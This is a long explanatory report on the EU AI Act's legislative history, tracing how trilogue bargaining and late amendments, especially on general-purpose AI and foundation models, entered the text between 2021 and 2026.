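# How late amendments and trilogue bargaining shaped the safety provisions of the EU AI Act

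## How an EU law is negotiated, and what counts as a late insertion

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021 as a product-safety law under which companies that make AI systems for certain sensitive uses would have to meet requirements before selling them, much as makers of lifts or toys already do. The European Parliament, elected by EU citizens, and the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, reached a political deal on the text in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 with several provisions that the Commission had not proposed, including duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, a duty of AI literacy (roughly, ensuring that staff who work with AI understand it) and some new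 bans. Parliament and the Council amended it for the first time in July 2026.

It is hard to judge whether such additions cause trouble later without knowing when each one entered the text and who had a chance to examine it. Both depend on the EU's legislative procedure, which is public at some stages and closed at others.

### From proposal to publication

Most EU laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council must agree on an identical text within three rounds of examination, called readings. According to the Council of the European Union's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, more than 85% of these laws pass at the end of the first reading or the beginning of the second. The AI Act passed at first reading.

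With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose a law. It usually attaches an impact assessment, a study of the problem, the options for dealing with it and their likely costs. EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD*, the official file on the AI Act, lists the assessment and its summary as staff working documents alongside the proposal. An impact assessment covers the text as the Commission wrote it, so a provision added later has no assessment at first. Advisory bodies then give opinions. The European Economic and Social Committee, the Committee of the Regions and the European Central Bank had given theirs on the AI Act by the end of 2021.

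In the Council, a working party of national experts goes through the proposal first. Harder disputes go up to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors. The Council then usually agrees on a position, called a general approach. It adopted its general approach on the AI Act unanimously in December 2022.

Parliament works through its committees, where a rapporteur (the member in charge of the file) drafts amendments to the Commission's text. The committee's report usually becomes Parliament's mandate, or negotiating position, without a vote on the individual amendments in plenary (the full Parliament) before talks begin. Del Monte, in *Understanding trilogue*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, counts 187 committee mandates between 2019 and 2024 and 93 from plenary votes. The AI Act's mandate came from plenary, where Parliament amended the proposal in June 2023 by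 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary, and sent the file back to committee for negotiation.

At that point there were three public versions of the law. Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate a single version in trilogues, which are closed negotiations that the EU treaties don't mention. The practice grew up informally in the 1990s, and Parliament's rules of procedure now regulate its own side of it. By Del Monte's figures, the institutions held 973 trilogue meetings between 2019 and 2024, a little over three for each file that went to trilogue. The AI Act took five at political level.

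Negotiators settle disputes in political trilogues. Parliament's team consists of the rapporteur, a committee chair or vice-chair, and "shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups. The Presidency, the member state that chairs the Council for six months, negotiates for the governments. Between trilogues, staff of the three institutions do much of the drafting in technical meetings. Del Monte acknowledges that the line between political and technical meetings is not always clear. In its handbook on the procedure, the European Parliament (2020) describes the Commission as a mediator and "honest broker", though Del Monte reports one expert's view that the Commission tends to defend its original draft.

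When the Presidency wants to move away from the general approach, it must write to Coreper with a proposed compromise and ask the ambassadors for "flexibilities". On the AI Act, Coreper revised the mandate in July, September and October 2023, and the Presidency went back to it twice more before the last trilogue. One of these requests, the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) of 7 July, shows how negotiators can agree on a provision before it is drafted. On two topics the Presidency had no compromise text to offer, "due to a very short time frame". It proposed that the negotiators agree on the main principles at the trilogue eleven days later and leave the drafting to technical staff afterwards.

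A trilogue deal is provisional. Coreper approves it for the Council, and Coreper's chair writes to the committee chair in Parliament to confirm it. The committee holds a single vote on the whole text, and then the plenary votes. Members of Parliament may still table amendments, but any that passes reopens the negotiation with the Council, so in practice the plenary vote is close to a yes-or-no vote on the deal. Lawyer-linguists revise the wording so that the text is legally consistent and means the same in all the official languages. Their corrections to the AI Act came in April 2024, a month after the plenary vote. The Council then adopts the act, the presidents of the two institutions sign it, and the EU publishes it in its Official Journal.

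### The four-column document

Negotiators work from a long table with one row for each article, paragraph or point. The first three columns hold the Commission's proposal, Parliament's mandate and the Council's mandate. The fourth holds the draft agreement, which officials rewrite after every meeting. Additions to the Commission's text appear in bold italics, and deletions are struck through.

The colour of each row shows how far the talks on it have got. Green means the negotiators have provisionally agreed the row at technical level, yellow means Parliament still has final checks to make, and red means the row needs a political decision. Square brackets mark words that depend on a larger dispute elsewhere in the text.

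Row 123, on military and security uses, was red when the Spanish Presidency circulated the table on 24 November 2023, twelve days before the last trilogue. It stands in the annex to the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) of that date, which has a fifth column for the Presidency's own proposals. In shortened form it reads:

| Commission proposal | Parliament's mandate | Council's mandate | Draft agreement | Presidency's proposal |
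|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Act does not apply to AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" | No wording of its own | The Act does not apply to systems used for activities outside the scope of EU law, and in any event for military, defence or national security activities, whoever carries them out | Empty | Part one: the Act does not affect member states' powers over public or national security. Part two: it does not apply to systems in so far as they are placed on the market, put into service or used for military or defence activities, whoever carries them out |

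The Presidency explained the split to the ambassadors. Parliament appeared unable to accept the Council's wording, so the Presidency rewrote the security clause to be about the powers of member states, borrowed a little wording from the Data Act, another recent law, and kept the Council's position on military uses. It then asked the ambassadors whether they could accept this compromise.

Row 113a of the same table is simpler. The Commission and Parliament columns are blank, the Council column adds importers and distributors to the list of those the Act covers, the draft agreement repeats the Council's words, and the row is green. A line underneath gives the text's origin as the Council's mandate. This layout is useful for tracing late additions. A blank first column means that the Commission did not propose the provision in that place, and if the second and third columns are blank too, the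 wording came out of the negotiation. However, a blank cell can also mean that the same idea appears a few rows away under another number.

Both of these Council notes are marked LIMITE, which restricts them to internal use. During the talks, people outside the institutions could read the three mandates, but they could follow changes to the fourth column only through an access request or a leak.

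### What the Commission proposed in 2021

The proposal had 85 articles and nine annexes (Inside Global Tech, *European Commission Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, 2021). *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traces much of its wording to a 2008 EU decision that serves as a template for product-safety laws, and sorts its contents by level of risk. The highest level covered four categories of practice that would be banned: two kinds of manipulation, "social scoring" by public authorities, and, with exceptions, real-time remote biometric identification of people (by facial recognition, for example) for law enforcement. The next level covered high-risk systems, which were AI in products already subject to EU safety law and AI for sensitive uses listed in an annex. Their providers would have to run a quality management system,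 draw up technical documentation, keep logs, put the system through a conformity assessment and affix the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. Lighter transparency duties would apply to systems that talk to people, read their emotions, categorise them by biometric data, or generate or manipulate images, sound and video. All other systems would fall under voluntary codes of conduct.

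The proposal contained no rules on general-purpose models. Its duties depended on a system's purpose, and a model that can do many things has no single purpose. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noticed part of this problem at the time. They pointed out that the ban on manipulation covered systems *intended* to distort behaviour, so a vendor could avoid it by selling a general-purpose system for the buyer to reconfigure.

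### Three degrees of lateness

From here on, "late insertion" means a provision that the 2021 proposal did not contain. The term is not a judgment of quality. Late insertions received quite different amounts of scrutiny before they became law, so it helps to group them by when they entered the text.

- Pre-trilogue insertions are provisions that one co-legislator, Parliament or the Council, added to its own mandate. They were public, and the other side had the wording in front of it when talks began. The Council's importers and distributors are an example.
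- Trilogue insertions are provisions that the negotiators first drafted between June and December 2023, with no counterpart in any of the three starting texts. A small one is a safeguard for police tests of AI systems on people who have not given consent, which the Presidency added in the weeks before the last trilogue. Parliament and the governments voted on provisions of this kind only as part of a finished package.
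- Post-deal changes are changes that came after the political deal of 9 December 2023, whether in the technical drafting that followed, in the lawyer-linguists' revision or through a later amending law.

The text of a law usually changes little after a trilogue deal. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), for example, describes the changes between the trilogue text and the final text of the 2026 amendment as "mainly technical". The 2023 deal needs a closer look because it was an agreement on principles, which left real choices to the people who drafted the text.

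Many provisions do not fit into one degree. Before the trilogues, Parliament added a duty to assess effects on fundamental rights, and during them the Presidency proposed a much lighter version. The entry and the rewording of such a provision need separate dates. The 2026 amendment also needs its own baseline. Measured against the 2021 proposal, everything new in it is a post-deal change. But it went through a full legislative procedure, with a Commission proposal of November 2025, and gained late insertions along the way. The proposal's title listed two regulations to be amended, and the final act's title lists three.

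### What counts as an implementation gap

An implementation gap, in the sense used in the sections that follow, exists when a duty in the law shows at least one of four signs:

- it applies later than the law first provided;
- it lacks the guidance, technical standards or competent authority that it needs in order to work;
- legislators rewrite it before anyone has enforced it;
- it misses a case that it was meant to cover.

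Some of these signs are more serious than others. Postponing a duty may well be sensible when no standards for it exist, but a duty that does not cover the main case it was written for has failed at its purpose. The last sign is also the hardest to establish, because it requires some evidence of what the legislators meant to cover.

Two problems complicate any attempt to link gaps with lateness. First, original provisions have gaps too. The requirements for high-risk systems were in the 2021 proposal, yet the 2026 amendment postponed them. The recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) cite delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. A list of late provisions that ran into difficulty therefore proves little unless the original provisions did better. Second, a duty that legislators rewrote in 2026 could be counted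 twice, as a post-deal change and as a sign of a gap. It is cleaner to count the rewriting as a gap in that duty, and to judge the duty's lateness by when it first entered the text.

### Timeline, April 2021 to July 2026

Parliament adopted its mandate nearly 26 months after the Commission proposed the Act, and the trilogues then took just under six months. The 2026 amendment took less than six months from proposal to deal, with negotiators working close to 2 August 2026, when most of the Act was due to start applying.

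The dates for the AI Act come from the Council of the European Union's *Timeline*, the EUR-Lex file, the Presidency's notes and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024). EUR-Lex dates the proposal a day later than the Council does. The dates for the amendment come mainly from the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and the amending act. The date of the failed trilogue comes from Stephenson Harwood's *EU Digital Omnibus Deal* (2026), the date of Coreper's approval from Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026), and the publication date from A&O Shearman.

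| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its general approach |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament votes its mandate; first political trilogue the same day |
| 18 July 2023 | Second trilogue |
| 2–3 October 2023 | Third trilogue |
| 24 October 2023 | Fourth trilogue |
| 6–9 December 2023 | Fifth trilogue, ending in the political deal |
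| 2 February 2024 | Coreper approves the final text |
| 13 February 2024 | Parliament's two lead committees approve it |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament adopts it in plenary |
| April 2024 | Corrigendum after the legal and linguistic check |
| 21 May 2024 | Council adopts the Act |
| 13 June 2024 | Signature |
| 12 July 2024 | Publication in the Official Journal |
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force |
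| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the amendment |
| 13 March 2026 | Council adopts its mandate |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its mandate |
| 28 April 2026 | Trilogue ends without agreement |
| 7 May 2026 | Political deal on the amendment |
| 13 May 2026 | Coreper approves the deal |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament adopts the amendment |
| 29 June 2026 | Council adopts it |
| 8 July 2026 | Signature |
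| 24 July 2026 | Publication as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
| 27 July 2026 | Entry into force |

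## What research on trilogues and rushed lawmaking has found

Scholars have written about trilogues since 2003, mostly about who wins in the closed meetings and whether the public can hold the winners to account. Far fewer have studied whether the resulting laws are well made, and fewer still whether they work once they apply. The evidence is therefore weakest on the questions that matter most for the AI Act's late insertions.

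### How common trilogues are

The European Parliament's activity report for 2019 to 2024, *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*, gives the stage at which laws passed in each parliamentary term since 1999. A treaty change that year first allowed the institutions to adopt laws at first reading.

| Term | Laws adopted | First reading | Early second reading | Second reading | Third reading |
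|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2004 | 405 | 28% | 25% | 25% | 22% |
| 2004–2009 | 447 | 72% | 10% | 13% | 5% |
| 2009–2014 | 495 | 85% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 2014–2019 | 401 | 89% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 2019–2024 | 415 | 86% | 14% | 0% | 0% |

An early second reading is also an informal deal, which the institutions strike after Parliament has voted its first-reading position but before the Council has adopted its own. Parliament then accepts the Council's text. In the last term, nearly all early second readings were budget-related files left over from before the 2019 elections, so the fall from 89% to 86% doesn't mark a return to the formal procedure.

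Some first-reading laws are agreed without a trilogue. Del Monte counts 118 such files out of 415 between 2019 and 2024, up from 28 out of 401 in the previous term. She attributes the rise to urgent procedures, which Parliament used heavily during the pandemic, and to acts that only codify existing law.

The rules encourage negotiators to reach an early deal. There are no time limits before the first reading, and a simple majority in Parliament is enough. At second reading, Parliament needs an absolute majority of its members to amend or reject the Council's position, and in the last term any majority required at least three political groups. According to the European Parliament, this put extra pressure on its negotiating teams to settle early.

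Almost every contested EU law now passes through trilogues, so researchers have hardly any recent laws passed without trilogues to use for comparison. The comparisons below rest mostly on laws from before 2017, and applying them to the AI Act deal of December 2023 takes some extrapolation.

Trilogues aren't always quick. In a doctoral thesis, *The Corridors of Power in Brussels*, Egendal (2025) reports a study by Toshkov and Rasmussen in which early agreements took longer on average than laws that followed the formal procedure. The difference arises because there are no deadlines before the first reading. Closed negotiations are therefore not necessarily rushed, though they can be when a deadline is near. In December 2023, for instance, the Spanish Presidency concluded the EU's migration and asylum package in a trilogue that ran for several days, aiming to finish before the 2024 European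 elections.

### Who gains

*Informal Negotiations in EU legislative Decision-Making* (2020), by Thomas Laloux, a political scientist at the University of Louvain, is a systematic review of research on trilogues. Laloux searched a large database for articles published between January 1999 and January 2019 and found 46 on the subject. Eighteen used statistics, 26 used interviews and documents, and two combined the approaches.

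Most of the articles on the balance of power between Parliament and the Council found that trilogues had strengthened Parliament. The usual explanation is that the Council has less time and staff for a long procedure, so it makes concessions to get an early deal. But two studies found no such effect, and in several case studies the compromise was close to what the Council had wanted. Egendal, who also covers newer work, concludes that the Council still does better than Parliament on average and that it is still unsettled whether trilogues widened or narrowed its lead. One study of aviation emissions trading found that business groups coped better with closed talks than public-interest groups did.

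The Commission's position matters more here because late insertions are not part of its proposal. If trilogues led Parliament and the Council to rewrite proposals more heavily, that would be a reason to expect late material in any law made this way. Cross and Hermansson found this effect in 2017, but a study by Kreppel a year later did not.

Laloux's *The effect of trilogues on the European Commission's success in legislative negotiations* (2024) offers a way to reconcile these findings, based on how studies count "trivial agreements." These are laws that Parliament and the Council adopted at first reading without negotiation because they already agreed. They make up about a fifth of the laws he studied and stay very close to the Commission's proposal. Cross and Hermansson grouped them with laws that went through the formal procedure, while Kreppel's sample of prominent laws contained none.

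Laloux studied 1,192 laws from 1999 to 2016. He measured how much each one changed by counting the word-by-word edits that turn the proposal into the final law and adjusting for length. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the chance that a given word of the proposal changed. He then ran the same regression twice, controlling for factors such as the proposal's complexity and disagreement within the institutions.

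- With the trivial agreements mixed into the comparison group, laws from trilogues scored 0.12 higher than the others, or about twelve more changed words in every hundred.
- With the trivial agreements in a category of their own, laws from trilogues scored 0.04 *lower* than laws that the institutions negotiated formally up to the second reading. Trivial agreements scored 0.28 lower.

Suppose, for illustration, that formally negotiated laws changed 50% of the proposal's words. On Laloux's estimates, laws from trilogues then changed 46% and trivial agreements 22%. The formal and trivial laws are about equally numerous, so their combined average is around 36%. Trilogues seem to add ten points of change compared with that average, but they changed four points less than the formally negotiated laws, where there was something to argue about.

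The second regression also explains more of the variation, 30% instead of 18%. The remaining difference of 0.04 is small, and it disappears when Laloux uses the total number of changes instead. He concludes that informal negotiation doesn't change Commission proposals more than the formal process does. He notes that the Commission may still defend its texts well, or may never have been able to.

Word counts are a limited measure because they can give a corrected date the same weight as a new definition. Even so, the finding counts against one simple objection to the AI Act's late insertions, that trilogues as such produce unusually heavy rewriting.

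Laloux and Delreux, whose 2021 study Egendal summarises, traced each word of 219 laws adopted between 2012 and 2018 to the stage at which it first appeared. On average, 63% came from the Commission's proposal, 33% from the positions that Parliament and the Council adopted before the trilogues, and 4% from the trilogues themselves. The proposal's share was lower when the institutions began further apart. Insertions before the trilogues are therefore a normal part of EU lawmaking. Trilogues add few words, but Egendal cautions that these may well include the most crucial or controversial parts of a law.

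The breadth of a proposal also seems to matter. Laloux and Panning found that proposals involving more Commission departments attracted more amendments. The AI Act was broad on Parliament's side. According to the European Parliament, more than four committees gave opinions on it to the committees in charge.

### Negotiators and their mandates

Every trilogue deal departs from at least one mandate, because negotiators have to merge two different texts. For late insertions, the important questions are whether negotiators depart further than the merger requires and whether anyone checks them.

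An early theory held that trilogue negotiators would bend the result towards their own views, because they control what their colleagues know about the talks. Interview studies gave the idea some support. In one case, on a regulation of advanced medical therapies, the rapporteur tried to bring in his own preferred amendments and the shadow rapporteurs undercut him. Statistical studies have mostly failed to find such a bias. Rasmussen and Reh compared negotiators' presumed preferences with the outcomes on 13 files and found no systematic advantage, though that is a small sample for a general claim.

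In 2018 Laloux and Delreux directly measured how much negotiators departed from their mandates. They departed more than a deal strictly required, and Parliament's negotiators did so more than the Council's. But in a later study, which Egendal also reports, Laloux found no sign that negotiators did this to defend positions unrepresentative of their institutions. One mundane explanation that fits both results is that negotiators who need an agreement look for new wording that neither side had thought of.

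Members of Parliament who aren't in a trilogue often can't follow the negotiations. Parliament's negotiators are supposed to report back to their committee after each trilogue, but Brandsma found that for most trilogues they reported late or not at all. Pennetreau and Laloux found that members mentioned the negotiations in only 64% of the plenary debates on the resulting laws, usually with little detail.

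The Council can still reject a deal after trilogue negotiators reach a provisional agreement, as it did twice on the coordination of social security. The European Parliament's activity report calls it a "rather new phenomenon" that more and more trilogue deals needed further negotiation before they could win a majority in the Council. This check can stop a deal that governments dislike, but it is much less likely to catch an unworkable clause that they find acceptable.

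### Two kinds of quality

The claim that trilogues damage the quality of EU law can mean that the text is badly drafted or that nobody examined what it would do. The research findings on drafting differ from those on scrutiny of the law's effects.

Closed talks can produce fairly well-drafted laws. A 2020 thesis by Hoppe, which Egendal singles out, found that the intensity of contacts, the venue and the style of bargaining all affect the final law. Negotiators who dealt with each other more in person trusted each other more, and that trust moved the talks into smaller, more informal settings and made them more cooperative. Handing the work from politicians to their staff also increased cooperation and brought in more technical expertise, which improved the legal quality of the text. Clauses that staff discuss for two months get this benefit, but it depends on time, so clauses that ministers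 and members of Parliament settle in the last hours of a final trilogue probably don't.

The findings are worse on how well lawmakers examine consequences. Leino-Sandberg, a legal scholar whom Egendal cites on transparency, argues that open talks would help ensure that lawmakers properly assess risks and alternatives. She draws on 63 interviews conducted between 2015 and 2020 with people in and around the EU institutions, and focuses on laws that require scientific or technical knowledge.

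Her interviewees described several ways in which scrutiny fails. Members of Parliament are mostly generalists, Parliament employs few experts, and its busiest committees have no time to hear outside experts, so lobbyists supply much of the expertise. National delegations in the Council sometimes received a hundred pages two days before the meeting to discuss them. Negotiators added phrases such as "where appropriate" and "if necessary" to win over individual governments. Towards the end of a negotiation, they knowingly accepted unclear wording to reach agreement.

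These are participants' accounts, and Leino-Sandberg had no openly negotiated laws to compare them with, so they can't show how much better open talks would work. Some of the faults, such as the shortage of experts in Parliament, would remain even if the transparency rules changed. But the accounts are firsthand, and they don't conflict with Hoppe's result, because competent staff can produce a legally tidy clause whose effects nobody has studied.

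### Whether amendments get an impact assessment

In principle, an impact assessment could fill that gap. In the 2016 agreement on better law-making, Parliament and the Council undertook to assess their own substantial amendments to Commission proposals, but only when they consider it appropriate and necessary. Even if they want an assessment, a provision that first appears between two trilogues leaves little time for one.

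Leino-Sandberg's interviewees said the Commission's analysis is generally the only one available in the negotiations. It covers the Commission's own proposal, though officials can extend it informally to a new clause. They also help negotiators with estimates and drafting, but they have a stake in the answer. Egendal cites work by Panning, who calls the Commission a "committed broker" that helps the other two institutions reach a deal while protecting its own preferences. When Parliament or the Council adds something to a law, the Commission is therefore the only body equipped to judge what it will cost, even though they are changing the Commission's draft.

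This is the most solid finding in the literature on late insertions, and it applies however late the insertion came. A Council addition that was public for a year before the trilogues may have had as little formal assessment as a clause added on the final night, but companies, academics and national authorities had time to notice problems with it.

### From text to compliance

Laloux's review found that scholars had studied how trilogues affect the EU institutions, but not the policies that trilogues produce. Some scholars had worried that negotiating quickly among a few people would hurt the quality and effectiveness of EU law. This worry was plausible, but the evidence did not cover what happened after laws were adopted.

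The claim that a poor text leads to poor compliance therefore rests largely on reasoning, which points both ways. Unclear duties are harder to follow, since companies can't tell what the law requires and regulators hesitate to punish them for guessing wrong. But a vague clause also leaves room to adapt a rule to circumstances the drafters didn't foresee, which may be useful for a fast-moving technology. Conflict between governments can also have opposite effects. A government that lost an argument in the Council may be slow to implement the law, but a hard-fought clause has also been read by many opponents, who are good at finding mistakes.

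The type of law also matters. Much EU legislation consists of directives, which member states must turn into national law, and national parliaments can clarify vague wording as they do so. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly, without that stage. Any clarification has to come from Commission guidelines, technical standards, a code of practice, the courts or an amendment. Vagueness in the Act should therefore show up first as missing guidance and only later as non-compliance.

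### Five expectations for the AI Act

One law can't support a statistical test, but the Act's provisions can be compared with each other. They were added at every stage of the lawmaking process, and the same institutions have had to put them into practice over the same few years. The research supports five expectations that partly conflict, and the fifth contradicts the first.

1. Gaps increase with lateness. If public scrutiny is what protects a provision, trilogue insertions and post-deal changes should show more signs of an implementation gap than additions from the two mandates, and those additions more than the 2021 proposal. The expectation fails if the original provisions did just as badly.
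2. Gaps gather where the institutions disagreed most. Negotiators buy agreement with open wording and leave the details to guidelines and standards, so the most disputed provisions should be the ones that lack guidance or that legislators soon rewrite. This should hold for disputed parts of the original proposal too.
3. Time with technical staff protects late text. A late provision that officials worked on for weeks should fit the rest of the Act, whereas one that politicians settled in the last days should need correction early. Lateness on the calendar would then matter less than the hours of drafting.
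4. Added duties arrive without the means to carry them out. Nobody formally estimated the staff, standards and authorities that they would need, so they should reach their starting dates without these more often than the duties that the Commission proposed and assessed.
5. Lateness does no harm in itself. Trilogues don't rewrite proposals more than the formal procedure does, and their closed setting can improve the drafting. On this view gaps follow the difficulty of the subject, and an original duty that depends on new standards or new authorities should run into as much trouble as a late one. Some late insertions should even close a gap, by covering a case that the proposal had missed.

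## 2021 to June 2023: general-purpose AI enters the text before the trilogues

The clearest case that the 2021 proposal missed was an AI system with no single purpose. The Council's first clause on such systems dates from 29 November 2021, a year before the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By then the Council had moved on to a second approach and then a third. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) recounts that ChatGPT's popularity still took EU legislators by surprise. By one estimate, it had 100 million monthly users two months after its release. Parliament took up the subject later than the Council and chose a different approach.

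### The Council's three approaches

Slovenia, which held the Presidency in the second half of 2021, circulated a first, partial compromise on 29 November, after 18 governments had sent in written comments. This *Presidency compromise text* (Council of the EU, 2021) added a new Article 52a on "general purpose AI systems". A recital (one of the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law) describes these as systems that can perform widely useful functions, such as image and speech recognition, translation and question answering. Under Article 52a, selling or using them "shall not, by themselves only" make them subject to the Act. Any company that gave such a system a regulated purpose, or built it into a regulated system, would become the provider, the party that has to meet the Act's requirements. These rules would apply whether or not the system was open source.

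The Presidency presented this as a clarification, with some justification, because the high-risk duties in the Commission's proposal already depended on a system's intended purpose. Outside commentators treated it as an exemption. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* describes the change as taking all general-purpose systems out of the law, and *Eyes of a peacock's feather*, a scholarly commentary on the same draft, groups it with the exemptions for national security and research. Either way, the company at the end of the supply chain bore the whole compliance burden. Under the recital, developers were to cooperate with such companies "as appropriate", but Article 52a did not require this.

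France took over the Presidency in January 2022 and reversed the approach. On 13 May it proposed deleting Article 52a and inserting Articles 4a, 4b and 4c near the front of the Act. France said in the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) that it wanted a better balance between providers of general-purpose systems and providers of the high-risk systems that use them.

The French drafters had to fit a system without a fixed purpose into rules written around purposes. They did it with an instruction on how to read the rules. Wherever the high-risk requirements mentioned an intended purpose, the provider of a general-purpose system had to read this as the *possible* use of its system as a high-risk system, or as a component of one. A provider whose system "may be used" in that way then had to meet a selection of the requirements:

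- risk management, data governance and technical documentation;
- part of the information that high-risk providers owe to users;
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- an internal conformity assessment, registration, the CE mark and monitoring after sale;
- cooperation with companies that wanted to build high-risk systems on top, with protection for trade secrets.

France left out logging, human oversight and the quality management system. Omitting human oversight makes sense, because a developer can hardly arrange for people to supervise a use it doesn't know about.

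Article 4b exempted providers that excluded high-risk uses in their instructions, if they did so in good faith and had no "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. A provider that later learned of a statistically significant pattern of misuse had to act. Article 4b also exempted small and medium-sized companies, so a powerful system from a small developer would have carried none of these duties.

Both drafts were restricted documents, but people outside the Council could follow the reversal. The think tank Open Future has published dated summaries with extracts in *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) and *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022).

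The Czech Presidency, in the second half of 2022, kept the French structure but changed how the requirements would take effect. The Council of the EU's *Fourth Presidency compromise text* (2022) records that the Czechs opened with a policy debate on 5 July and based their next draft on its outcome. Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council specifies European Commission's means of action* reports that, for a working party meeting on 29 September, the Presidency proposed a role for the Commission in the requirements for general-purpose systems. The position the member states eventually agreed on leaves the Commission to adapt the obligations through implementing acts, a provision that Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* traces to the earlier Czech drafts.

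An implementing act is a detailed rule that the Commission adopts under a power in an existing law, after a committee of national experts has voted on the draft. Parliament has no vote. Article 4b of the general approach of 6 December 2022 required the Commission, within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, to adopt implementing acts that would "specify and adapt" the high-risk requirements for general-purpose systems.

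This was broader on paper than the French version, because Article 4b now referred to the whole chapter of high-risk requirements, but it settled less. None of the requirements would bind a developer until the implementing acts applied, so if the Commission missed its deadline, the duty would not start. The Council also expected the Commission to base its choices on a detailed impact assessment, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022). The governments had added the duty before anyone had formally assessed its effects.

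The Council of the EU's *Statement by Germany* (2022), dated 25 November, shows that the text was on its way to ministers five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT played no part in it. Germany supported the text but referred to improvements it had requested in writing on 8 November.

### Arguments over inclusion

Business groups wanted general-purpose AI left out of the Act. Shortly before the Council adopted its position, BusinessEurope, the European employers' confederation, objected that broad regulation of such systems "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". Eight days after the adoption, Bitkom, the German digital industry association, made the same complaint in its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022). The Act sorts AI by the risk of its uses, so on this view it shouldn't cover a product that doesn't yet have a use. Bitkom accepted that developers should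 cooperate with companies further down the supply chain, but thought this was enough.

The United States government objected on practical grounds. *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules*, a press report from the Czech Presidency, describes an American "non-paper", an informal document setting out a government's position. In it, the US warned that risk-management duties for general-purpose AI providers could prove "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible". It also opposed requiring providers to help customers comply if that meant disclosing trade secrets. The report names Microsoft and IBM as leading providers, which suggests that in 2022 people largely pictured general-purpose AI as services, such as speech and image recognition, that other companies plug into their products.

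Bitkom's second objection, to the implementing acts, seems to me stronger than its first.

 

Bitkom argued that the legislators were leaving the central question of what a developer has to do to the Commission. It said companies could not prepare for requirements that did not yet exist, and Parliament would have no say in them. It asked for the article itself to require an impact assessment and regular consultation. Its other edits would have taken the text most of the way back to the Slovenian version. A developer would have lost its exemption only by actively promoting high-risk uses, and it could have passed its duties to a customer by written agreement.

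*A law for foundation models* (Zenner, 2023) sets out the main argument for including general-purpose AI in the Act. Kai Zenner was an adviser in the European Parliament and head of office to Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party. He writes that under the Commission's draft, a company that built a product on someone else's model would be responsible for design choices and training data it could not inspect. The company would risk fines of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, while the model's developer would have no responsibility. Zenner expected this to hurt small European companies most. His argument is a fairly good answer to the objection about risk-based logic, since some of the risk in a high-risk product comes from the model inside it.

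Pressure to include general-purpose AI in the Act grew after ChatGPT's release. Researchers such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru had warned about large models for years, and in 2023 two non-profit organisations, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, published open letters calling for caution, without requesting a particular article. In a position paper for the trilogues, cited by Gstrein and colleagues, the Future of Life Institute asked for the legal definition of general-purpose systems to include both foundation models and generative AI. European Digital Rights and other civil society groups pressed for more attention to fundamental rights across the whole Act.

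### Parliament's Article 28b

Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led Parliament's work on the Act as rapporteurs. By mid-June 2022 members had submitted more than 3,000 amendments, according to Statewatch's *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act*, so most of the amendments Parliament worked from predate ChatGPT.

The article on foundation models came much later. Zenner says it resulted from "a first brainstorming at the end of the political negotiations" among the members. In the less than seven months between ChatGPT's release and the plenary vote of 14 June 2023, Parliament added a definition of foundation models, separate duties for their developers, and further duties for generative AI. The same mandate also added more bans and a duty of AI literacy.

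The mandate defines a foundation model as one that developers have trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output, and made adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The wording stays close to a definition from Stanford University. CMS Law-Now's *AI Act*, a law firm's guide to the mandate, notes that simpler multi-purpose systems, which can't be adapted so widely, fall outside it. It also lists what a developer had to do under Article 28b before releasing a model:

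- **Risks.** Before and during development, identify, reduce and document the harm that the model could foreseeably do to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law. Zenner's example is language bias: OpenAI knew that GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, had learned from a web that is more than 60% English.
- **Data.** Use only datasets under proper data governance, with checks on whether the sources are suitable and biased.
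- **Performance and safety.** Reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life.
- **Energy.** Follow standards for cutting the use of energy and other resources.
- **Documentation.** Write technical documentation and usable instructions for the companies that build on the model, and keep the documentation for ten years.
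- **Quality management.** Set up a quality management system.
- **Registration.** Enter the model in an EU database.

Providers of foundation models used in generative AI, and companies that turned a foundation model into a generative system, had three more duties. They had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system, train and design the model with safeguards against output that breaks EU law, and publish a detailed summary of the copyrighted material in the training data.

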